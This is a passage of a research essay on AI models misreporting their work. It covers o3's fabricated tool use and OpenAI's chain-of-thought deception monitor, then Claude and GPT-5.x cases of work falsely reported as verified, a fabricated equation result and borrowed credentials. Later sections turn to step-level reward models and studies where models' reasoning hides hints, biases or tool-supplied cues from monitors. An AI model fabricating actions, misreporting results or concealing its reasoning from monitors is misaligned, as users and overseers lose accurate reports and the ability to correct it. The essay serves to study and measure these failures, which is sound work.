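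The most natural explanation for the MacBook claim is imitation of human text. Programmers often write that they ran something on their own machine, and a language model learns from millions of such sentences. Some of o3's claims also seem to have gained it nothing, such as having spent a weekend reading a document that it had processed in seconds. But if imitation were the only cause, fabricated actions should be common before reinforcement learning and no more common after it. Yin and colleagues found an increase, although their model was already inventing tools a third of the time at the start. The behaviour may therefore begin as imitation and become more common when it is rewarded.

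Small-scale experiments show that reward can be enough to cause bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that small models usually learned to bluff when an uncheckable verdict earned more reward than an honest attempt would on average. They rewarded bluffing deliberately, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's training taught o3 to bluff in the same way. The comparison of o1 with o1-preview suggests that it did, but the mathematics result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, because false claims increased there without earning any reward.

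The experiment proposed earlier, in which copies of one model receive the same training except for the grader's access to the trace, would best show whether reward causes fabrication. Researchers could give each copy the same no-tool test at regular intervals, in a harness known to work. If fabrication rises only in the copy whose grader sees just the final answers, reward is the cause. Imitation and role-play would not produce this gap, because both copies start from the same text and face the same prompts.

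For models that already exist, the method of Højmark and colleagues offers a test that needs fewer resources. Researchers could train one copy on documents claiming that graders read every tool log, and another on documents claiming that they read only the final answer, then remove the code tool from both. If the first copy admits more often that the tool is missing, its false claims depend partly on what it expects a grader to see. If the two copies behave alike, the model could be imitating people, or it could have learned from reward to make false claims without any notion of a grader. Only the training experiment would distinguish these explanations.

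## Records of real use

Tests with missing tools show what a model does when it can't do the work, but it can carry out most real requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time when testers removed the images that the questions were about. In ordinary conversations, an automatic monitor flagged about 4.8% of its responses as deceptive.

### A monitor that reads the chain of thought

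OpenAI ran this monitor over a large set of conversations chosen to represent real traffic, some with o3 and some with a near-final version of GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. The monitor checked each chain of thought for deception, which OpenAI defines as a final text that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The flagged share was 2.1% for GPT-5 thinking, less than half the share for o3.

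This definition covers both fabricated actions and answers that hide the model's uncertainty, and the totals mix minor cases with serious ones. GPT-5 thinking did worse than o3 in one category. It more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required them, although in many of these cases it had nothing relevant to cite.

The monitor also makes mistakes. On an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated its precision at 81%, meaning that 81% of its flags were right, and its recall at 84%, meaning that it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If both figures hold in real traffic, then

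$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

In 1,000 responses from o3, the monitor flags 48 as deceptive, and about 39 of those flags are correct. Those 39 are 84% of the deceptive responses, so about 46 of the 1,000 are deceptive. In 1,000 responses from GPT-5 thinking, it flags 21, 17 of them correctly, and about 20 are deceptive. The resulting deception rates, 4.6% and 2.0%, are close to the flag rates because false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out.

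However, the monitor is unlikely to have the same precision for both models, because precision falls as deception becomes rarer. If its precision is 81% for o3, it wrongly flags about 1% of o3's honest responses. If it wrongly flags the same share of GPT-5 thinking's honest responses, nine or ten of the 21 flags are false, precision drops to 55%, and the true rate of deception is about 1.4%. The o3 rate would then be 3.4 times the GPT-5 thinking rate, compared with 2.3 times in the published figures.

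### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can monitor real traffic only once people are using the model. To get an estimate before release, OpenAI began replaying old conversations, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) was the company's first to include the results. The researchers took people's conversations with GPT-5.2, removed the last answer from each, and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. An AI judge then labelled the new answers.

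*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the full procedure. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic, keep the conversation up to that point, and have the new model answer. An automatic audit then looks for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. Next, the researchers fix a grading prompt for each category, and the share of answers that the judge flags is the forecast. For deception and similar categories, the judge also reads the model's full reasoning. Once the model is in use, the same judge labels real conversations with it, so anyone at the company can check how accurate the forecast was.

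One advantage of this method is that models rarely classify the conversations as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of standard tests. This matters for hidden work because a reward-seeking model, like the later versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied, might describe its work honestly in a recognizable test and less honestly elsewhere.

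The replays leave out business accounts, developers using OpenAI's API, and Codex, the company's coding agent. They also leave out every conversation with an attached file, so these figures wouldn't include a case where a user uploads a contract and the model falsely claims to have read it.

Most of the largest forecasting errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. To measure these differences, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The questions and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in results had to come from the replay software or from chance. Without this difference, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in how the replay software and the real product generated answers, which they have since fixed.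 Tools remain a harder problem, because a replayed search may not return what a live search would have, and a model's account of its work depends on what its tools return.

### False claims by GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues later published GPT-5.4's real rates beside a revised set of forecasts. They had improved the replay software after the model's release, but finalized the new forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The table gives the number of flagged answers per 100,000.

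| What the model did | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as true what its reasoning indicated was false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claimed to have finished a task or answered a question when it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presented uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstated tool results or invented them | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
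| Claimed first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claimed to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Used the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

False claims about finished tasks, tool results and background work are the categories closest to fabricated actions. For GPT-5.4 they add up to 474 in 100,000 answers, or about one in 210, if no answer belongs to two categories. All seven rows add up to 1.1%, about half the rate that OpenAI's earlier monitor found for GPT-5 thinking. The categories and the grading have changed since then, so the lower rate may not reflect an improvement.

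The most important change is that false statements about tools became three times as common. OpenAI had concluded in the GPT-5.4 card that very significant increases in misbehavior were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories, but the revised forecast predicted this increase. That forecast came from conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. If the new model already misreported its tools three times as often in those old conversations, a change in what users asked can't be the main reason for the increase. But the rates count all answers, including those that involved no tools, so a model that calls tools more often has more chances to misreport them.

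Replay has a mixed record as a general forecasting method. It predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well as assuming the same rates as for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, including hateful and violent content, and replay was closer than this assumption for 11 of them. It was closer for eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its least accurate forecast was for use of the browser as a calculator, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

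Rates also vary from week to week while a single model is in use, partly because OpenAI changes the model's instructions. In a typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. The difference between 256 and 259 false claims of finished work is therefore not evidence that the models differ, though a tripling is harder to attribute to weekly variation.

### Can outsiders check these figures?

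Only OpenAI has its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outside researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to share them. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models and compared how often faults appeared with the rates in private traffic. The estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. Because the real rates differ from one another by a factor of up to 10,000, estimates this rough still separate common faults from rare ones.

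Outside researchers usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge but left the tool calls visible, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because the judge could no longer see the doubts that the model had left out of its answer.

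Sheahan and Carroll report that the estimates' errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with longer tasks and tools as in the other categories. The six include false claims of finished work, false statements about tools and false claims of background work. The 37-fold figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of about 4 across the misalignment categories, most of which belong to this group, so the finding that the errors were larger is more reliable than the reported ratio. They were probably larger because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and few resemble work with an agent. Outsiders therefore have the weakest data on the false claims most relevant to this topic.

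### 886 uses of Claude at Anthropic

Anthropic has published a smaller but more detailed record of longer tasks. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a sample of 886 day-to-day uses by Anthropic staff. Claude read the transcripts and looked for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped the problems.

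In 41 of the 886 uses (4.6%), the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In three (0.3%) it invented key details it had never observed, and in 16 (1.8%) it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. Allowing only for chance, the true rate of these false reports could be from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Anthropic collected the cases to show where the model falls short of human researchers and doesn't present them as a measured error rate.

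The largest group consists mostly of careless work. In one case, an employee asked the model to watch a software release for faults. The model reported "no error signal at all", but it had searched for only one kind of error while tens of thousands of another kind accumulated under different names. When the fault became obvious, the model's first investigation undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. The model had run the search it reported, so it did not fabricate an action, but the employee could not tell from the first report how little it had checked.

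A second case is much closer to answer B in the rents example. The model rebuilt a workflow that produces a revenue report, ran several checks on the code without executing it, and told the user that the result was "verified end-to-end". The user immediately ran the workflow, and it failed. The checks supported part of the claim, which probably made it easier to believe. A grader who saw that the log was full of commands would also have to know the difference between checking a program's structure and running it.

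In the third case, the model was looking for security problems in a new feature that stores passwords and other credentials. It opened a test session to find out whether two credentials with the same name could be confused, but did nothing further in that session. It still reported the confusion as a real problem and warned that one customer's requests might run with another customer's credentials. When the user asked for proof, the model checked the session and found no recorded activity. Counting the session's events would have shown that the claim was untested before anyone read the report.

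Anthropic's percentages look similar to OpenAI's, but they count different things. OpenAI's figures are for single answers, while one use of Claude can run to hundreds of turns. Suppose a model falsely claims to have finished its work in 0.26% of turns, as GPT-5.4 did in chat, and each turn is independent of the rest. In a session of 50 turns, the chance of at least one such claim is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0026)^{50} \approx 12\%$$

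A problem that seems too rare to matter in a single answer can come up regularly for someone who works with an agent all day. The 12% figure is not an estimate for Claude, because real turns aren't independent and many only carry out a command without reporting anything.

Anthropic reported a related fault in its July 2026 card for another model, Claude Opus 5. It found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

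### Coding agents inside OpenAI

A new model can also improve in chat while getting worse in agentic work. OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast about 30% fewer false claims of finished work than with GPT-5.5. The statistical test was lenient, with a one-in-ten threshold and no correction for testing many categories at once. In replays of coding work by OpenAI's own staff, however, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did. Most of the examples involve deleted data or borrowed credentials, but OpenAI also saw the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results.

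In one of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. According to the monitor's summary, the model knew that it hadn't. When someone challenged the claim, it emerged that the script had been given the known target value and that the integral supposedly behind the result had never produced it. Outcome feedback is usually most reliable when the answer is known, but here the known answer made the result easy to fabricate, and a grader that compared the final number with the correct one would have accepted the work.

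OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives figures for a more recent model. The researchers replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It would have been dangerous to let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another language model supplied the tool results, using a reconstructed copy of the user's files. A judge comparing the replays with the original work mistook Astra's replay for the original 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

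Serious misbehavior was rare, with 34 flagged tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. Less serious flags were common, at 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. These flags cover overstated confidence and exaggerated success, but also cheating and searches for credentials, so 13.6% is not the rate at which Astra misreports its work. OpenAI reports that flags for deception and concealed uncertainty both fell.

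There are two reasons to be careful with this improvement. The first is that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. This doesn't seem to explain the fall in serious flags, since the gap between the models was slightly larger once OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model raised this possibility. The second, more troubling reason is that the monitor judges misbehavior from the chain of thought, where Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating, so the monitor may have missed some of Astra's misbehavior.

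A simple test in which the models had no search tool suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did. The researchers scored only the final message in this test, so a change in how openly the model reasons couldn't have affected the result.

### False claims that nobody caught

In all three of Anthropic's cases described above, the model admitted its error in the transcript after the release went wrong, the workflow failed, or the user asked for proof. Claude can easily find such cases afterwards. If the revenue workflow had happened to run, the claim "verified end-to-end" would still have been false, but the user would have had no reason to complain. Claude would have had to compare the claim with the commands to catch it. Anthropic's counts therefore probably overrepresent false claims that caused trouble.

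OpenAI's monitor doesn't depend on complaints, but its measured recall of 84% depends on the conversations in the test set. Half of all false claims might leave no sign in the chain of thought, and the people who assembled the test set might have missed all of these. In that case, the monitor's real recall would be 42%, and o3's true rate would be about 9.3%, twice the earlier estimate. There is no evidence for this particular split, but the published figures are compatible with either rate.

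Both methods could miss Answer B. Its percentages are correct, so no user comes back to complain. If the model wrote "checked three sources" out of habit, the claim might never appear in its reasoning. Only the missing tool calls would show that it hadn't checked them.

### From counts to causes

A count of false claims also doesn't show why a model makes them. OpenAI names imitation of deceptive text and reward from fallible graders as possible causes. Claude may also have written "verified end-to-end" because it had lost track of which checks it had run.

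Examining a model's internal activations can rule out some explanations for fabrication. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5 fabricated information while its activations indicated that it recognized this as undesirable, so simple confusion can't explain them. But the activations could look the same whether the model learned the habit from human text or from reward.

The replay method could get closer to an answer because it holds the conversation fixed while the model changes. So far OpenAI has mostly used it to compare one released model with the next, but these models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. A developer could instead replay the same conversations with versions of a single model saved before and after each training stage, and count the claims that the trace contradicts. If false claims about tools rose sharply during preference training, that stage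 would be the most likely cause, and researchers could repeat it with a grader that sees the trace.

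## Feedback on reasoning steps

If graders can't see how a model reached its answer, a developer can have the model write out its reasoning and reward the steps. Researchers have studied this method most thoroughly in mathematics, where a reader can often find a mistaken step even when the final answer is correct.

### From steps to a score

A step-level reward model, usually called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution. To build one, a developer splits solutions into steps, usually at line breaks, and gets a label for each step from a person or a program. The developer then trains a language model to predict the labels from the problem and the solution so far. Its predictions still have to become a single score. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability that step *t* is correct, the usual score for a solution with *T* steps is the product:

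$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Multiplying the step scores together estimates the probability that every step is correct. It also penalizes longer solutions, since fifty steps scored at 98% each give a product of 36%. Some developers use the lowest step score instead.

Here is an invented example. Anna and Ben each buy four theatre tickets at £7 each. Anna also buys two programmes at £6 each, and Ben buys a £3 drink and a £2 snack. How much more does Anna spend than Ben?

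| Step | What the model writes | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna's programmes cost 2 × £6 = £12 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Ben's drink and snack cost £3 + £2 = £5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Four tickets cost 4 × £7 = £27 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Anna spends £27 + £12 = £39 and Ben spends £27 + £5 = £32 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Anna spends £39 − £32 = £7 more | 0.95 |

The tickets cost £28, but the mistake affects both totals equally, so the answer of £7 is still right. Outcome feedback therefore gives this solution full marks. Multiplying the step scores gives about 0.04, while a flawless solution that scored 0.98 on every step would get 0.90.

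Human labels are expensive, so many developers label steps automatically. They have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known answer. This measures whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step is true, so the false step 3 in the theatre problem gets a perfect label. Any continuation that carries the £27 through both totals still arrives at £7.

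### Two early experiments in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and the researchers labeled that step and all later steps as incorrect.

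One study measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a right answer, how often a step was wrong. Checking final answers against a key would miss those wrong steps. In one example, the model writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrives at the correct number of face masks.

| How the model learned | How the researchers chose its answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
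|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rewarding correct answers produced almost as many correct answers as imitating worked solutions, but it left many more bad steps in the solutions that reached them. The step-error figures are rough. The 12.4% figure could be as low as 2.1% if both annotators had to object to a step, or as high as 22.8% if one objection was enough.

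The outcome reward model did surprisingly well at judging steps. It was trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with labels based on the final answer 77% of the time. When Uesato and colleagues used it to train another model, with only a few human-written solutions as examples, only 5.5% of that model's right answers contained a wrong step. They suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a reward model like this than working out the answer.

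They also warn that this may not hold elsewhere. In mathematics, a bad step usually spoils the answer, so even a grader that scores only answers benefits from checking the steps. Hidden work often lacks that connection. In the rents example, both percentages were correct even though the check of three sources was skipped.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the project, stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because each one had to contain a mistake the model had missed. A smaller experiment suggested that selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

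For each of 500 test problems, the finished reward model picked one solution from many written by a version of GPT-4, and 78.2% of its picks were correct. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, 72.9% of its picks were correct, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed, using the large step-level model in place of human labelers. Step labels produced better reward models at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large model also produced better reward models than labels from the answer key, probably because the large model could reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning. That accounts for part of the advantage of step labels, and the rest presumably comes from showing the reward model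 where a solution went wrong.

Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers between process and outcome feedback. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to scale, since in their own data a small amount of process feedback worked about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback.

But they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They never trained the model that wrote the solutions against it, so that model had no chance to learn which steps merely look right. Their results show that step labels produce a better reward model, but are weaker evidence about what a model learns when trained against it.

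### Better labels, and training against them

Cheap labels have drawbacks. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of labels while building reward models for Alibaba's Qwen team. In the results below, the first column gives accuracy when the reward model picked the best of eight solutions, and the second combines how often it located the first wrong step with how often it accepted a solution with no wrong steps.

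| Source of step labels | Solutions | Picking the best of eight | Finding wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Eight continuations per step | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |

The three reward models rank in opposite order in the two columns. The one trained on human labels was best at finding mistakes and, by a small margin, worst at picking answers. None of the three picked answers better than a majority vote (66.2%).

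Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how researchers test these models. When a reward model picks the best of eight solutions, a right answer counts as a success even if its steps are wrong, so a lenient model does well. They also found that many existing step-level reward models gave their lowest score to the last step, which contains the answer. This suggests that the models had shifted back to judging outcomes, so a developer who uses one to check reasoning might mostly be checking the answer. As a remedy, the team kept only solutions where the AI judge and the continuations agreed about the first error. This discarded about 60% of the data, but a model trained on the rest found wrong steps about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

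Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, went further and trained a policy on the quality of its reasoning. They began with a small Qwen model trained on outcomes alone and classified the flaws in the reasoning behind its correct answers. Some were harmless slips, as in the theatre problem. Others were what they call miracle steps, where the derivation fails and the model then states the correct result without justification.

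The researchers suspected that the model had memorized many of these results, so they made it answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. Similarly, in answer B about rents, the model recalled the right figures and wrote an account of work to fit them.

Larger models also reached right answers by unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which the small model had reached the right answer only in this way. On these problems, GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose problems that are easy to get right by unsound reasoning.

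Their reward model scores the whole solution against a rubric for that problem. On a 30-problem contest from 2024, the model trained with outcome feedback solved 26.7% of the problems soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts, while the model trained with rubrics solved 62.6%. The rubrics also made miracle steps 71% less common. For 21.3% of the problems, the rubric-trained model still reached the right answer only through unsound reasoning.

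Similarly, *FaithRL* (2026) rewards a model for steps that the available evidence supports. The share of supported steps rose steadily during training, while two methods without this step-level reward did not meaningfully improve it. So policies can learn better steps from step-level feedback, at least when the grader can check the steps against a rubric or a body of evidence.

### Is the written reasoning the reasoning done?

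Every step in a solution can be valid even though the model found the answer some other way. This matters a great deal if a grader treats the chain of thought as evidence of what the model did, but not much for a proof, because a valid proof is just as good if its author guessed the result first.

Nobody can observe a model's real reasoning and compare it with the written version, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) acknowledges. Researchers therefore test indirectly whether the written reasoning is faithful. They change something in the prompt and, if the answer changes, check whether the written reasoning mentions what they changed.

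In 2025 Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For more troubling hints, including one that described unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% and 19% respectively. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average much longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

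Anthropic then tried outcome feedback on hard mathematics and programming problems, on the theory that a model that relies more on its chain of thought might also reveal more of its actual reasoning there. The rate of mentioning hints rose by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another before levelling off at 28% and 20%. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models chose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

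Multiple-choice questions may make models' chains of thought look less faithful than they are. A model can pick an option without reasoning, so it can leave a hint it used out of its chain of thought without hurting its answer. Anthropic points out that leaving the hint out would be harder on a problem the model can solve only by writing out the steps.

Reasoning models still describe what influenced their answers more often than older models do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. They also found some evidence that training with reward models lowers faithfulness, which would fit the idea that reward models score a respectable explanation higher than a true one.

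A preliminary study from 2025, *Do models say what they learn?*, shows that a chain of thought can be misleading even when the answer depends on it. The researchers rewarded a small Qwen model for approving loans to Canadians and rejecting Americans. The model soon followed this rule 99.5% of the time, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. When yearly expenses exceeded income by 1,090 dollars, its reasoning treated the shortfall as minor for a Canadian but as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American.

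The researchers then swapped the applicant's nationality in the prompt but kept the original reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the written reasoning mostly determined the decision, even though it left out the real reason. A grader who scored these steps one at a time would find little wrong, since either view of the shortfall is defensible. The bias shows up only when someone compares two applicants.

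### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested for unfaithful reasoning without artificial hints or biased rewards. They used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself. They asked each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the two versions differed in accuracy by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a wider bias towards "yes" or "no".

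The rates across 4,834 pairs were much lower than in the hint experiments. GPT-4o-mini's rate was the highest, at 13.5%. The rate was 0.37% for R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a modest thinking budget.

One pair of questions concerns an Indian river and an Argentine salt flat. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered "no". A rater who saw only one of these arguments might accept it. In a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the models used the same facts in both answers and changed only the argument, so those contradictions didn't arise simply because different wording brought different facts to mind.

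Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example with *n* = 2, found that it failed, and then claimed a general result "after careful examination of the constraints", though the solution contains no such examination. This closely resembles a fabricated action, but the claimed work is reasoning, so it couldn't be checked against a tool log. A grader who knows mathematics can still reject the step because it lacks the argument the proof needs.

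They conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting a bad answer than for certifying a good one. That seems right, because a gap in a proof is a good reason to distrust it, while a smooth explanation is only weak evidence that the model reached its answer that way.

### Information that arrives through a tool

Most of these tests put the relevant information in the user's message, but an agent finds much of what it uses through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this difference matters. Its test, FACE-Eval, asks about a contested matter, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and supplies a cue to the user's leanings. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails or browsing history. The same wording appears either in the user's message or in a tool result.

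The researchers looked for more than a mention of the cue. They counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. From this they calculated how often a model followed the preference without stating that decision:

$$\text{unstated adoption} = \text{share that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those that state it})$$

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those state the decision, unstated adoption is 30%.

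All 15 models, which ranged from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1. Models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. They adopted cues without saying so 3 to 21 points more often when the cues came from tools.

Instructions didn't reliably fix this. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute information to its source, the gap in unstated adoption narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because they became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

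Some of the answers that side with the user without mentioning the cue may not have been influenced by it. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model already took a firm position without a cue. If cues from tools influence fewer answers, a larger share of the matches will be coincidences, and the models will seem less open about the cues' influence than they are. The researchers also wrote the tool call themselves, so the models never chose to look anything up.

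Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn about hidden work from chains of thought. As a monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna detected tailored answers slightly better when it could read the reasoning behind them, but only when the cues were in the user's message. When the cues came from tools, the reasoning made no detectable difference. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, detected tailored answers better with the reasoning for both kinds of cue.

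### Should anyone reward the chain of thought?

Lightman and colleagues argue that outcome feedback is risky because a model can learn to exploit any flaw in the measure of success, whereas process feedback directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. The miracle steps are an example of this risk, since outcome feedback did nothing to discourage them.

Uesato and colleagues also argue that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could increase its reward by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead score each action on its merits when it happens, the assistant gets no reward for a nudge's later effects. This requires graders to understand each action, which is difficult when the actions are an expert's.

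OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that strong training pressure on chains of thought can make them less informative without eliminating misbehavior, and recommends against applying such pressure. Losing that information would be serious because monitors of real traffic depend on models writing down what they are doing.

Developers can also apply such pressure by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for this and warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehavior look unintentional. Later models could inherit the habit if developers use the affected models to start training them. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment doesn't rely much on chains of thought.

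The two sides are partly talking about different rewards. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* separates the reward that depends only on a model's output from the reward that depends only on its written reasoning, which helps show where the two rewards conflict. In the theatre problem, the model can raise the score of step 3 only by writing £28, which is the correct figure. But if a grader marks down the sentence "I am guessing this figure", the model can either stop guessing or stop writing the sentence. Leaving out the sentence is usually easier, and if guesses tend to be right, the reward for the output gives the model no reason to stop guessing.

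Leaving the chain of thought alone doesn't make it faithful either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes how reasoning often becomes more informative early in outcome training and later stops improving or gets worse, much as Anthropic's rates levelled off. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training for informative reasoning directly. This is difficult because a grader can more easily reward a disclosure for being present than for being true. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reward models give high scores to plausible but unfaithful explanations because they have no access to what caused the answer.

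Some developers compromise by making the reward for reasoning depend on the result. One method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) rewards good reasoning about code only if the finished program is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) also keeps checks on the final answer alongside its step scores, because a step-level reward model is trained to estimate quality and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. Tying the reward to the result stops a model from earning credit for elegant reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. It wouldn't help with answer B, because the percentages there are right and the model would still be rewarded for falsely saying it had checked them.

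### Which steps a grader can check

Feedback on reasoning steps works best for arithmetic and formal proof, because the written step is the work itself and a grader can test it without knowing where it came from. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a reward model that reads proofs in ordinary language. Code also allows some checks of this kind. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each operation against the types of data it is declared to accept and return, which needs no human labels. This type check can confirm that a step returns a number but not that the number is correct.

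Actions are harder to judge. Developers may not know until the task ends, if then, whether an agent was right to open one file before another, so they often estimate an action's value from the eventual result. This has the same weakness as the continuation method, which gave full marks to an incorrect total of £27 for four £7 tickets.

Research and professional advice involve both steps that a grader can check and steps that call for judgment. *FaithMed* (2026) trains medical models with rubrics for asking a question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the answer. A grader with the retrieved study can check whether the model reported its result correctly, but two competent doctors might disagree about whether the model gave the study the right weight for a particular patient. If the grader rewards whichever appraisal sounds more careful, it is again rewarding the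 appearance of diligence.

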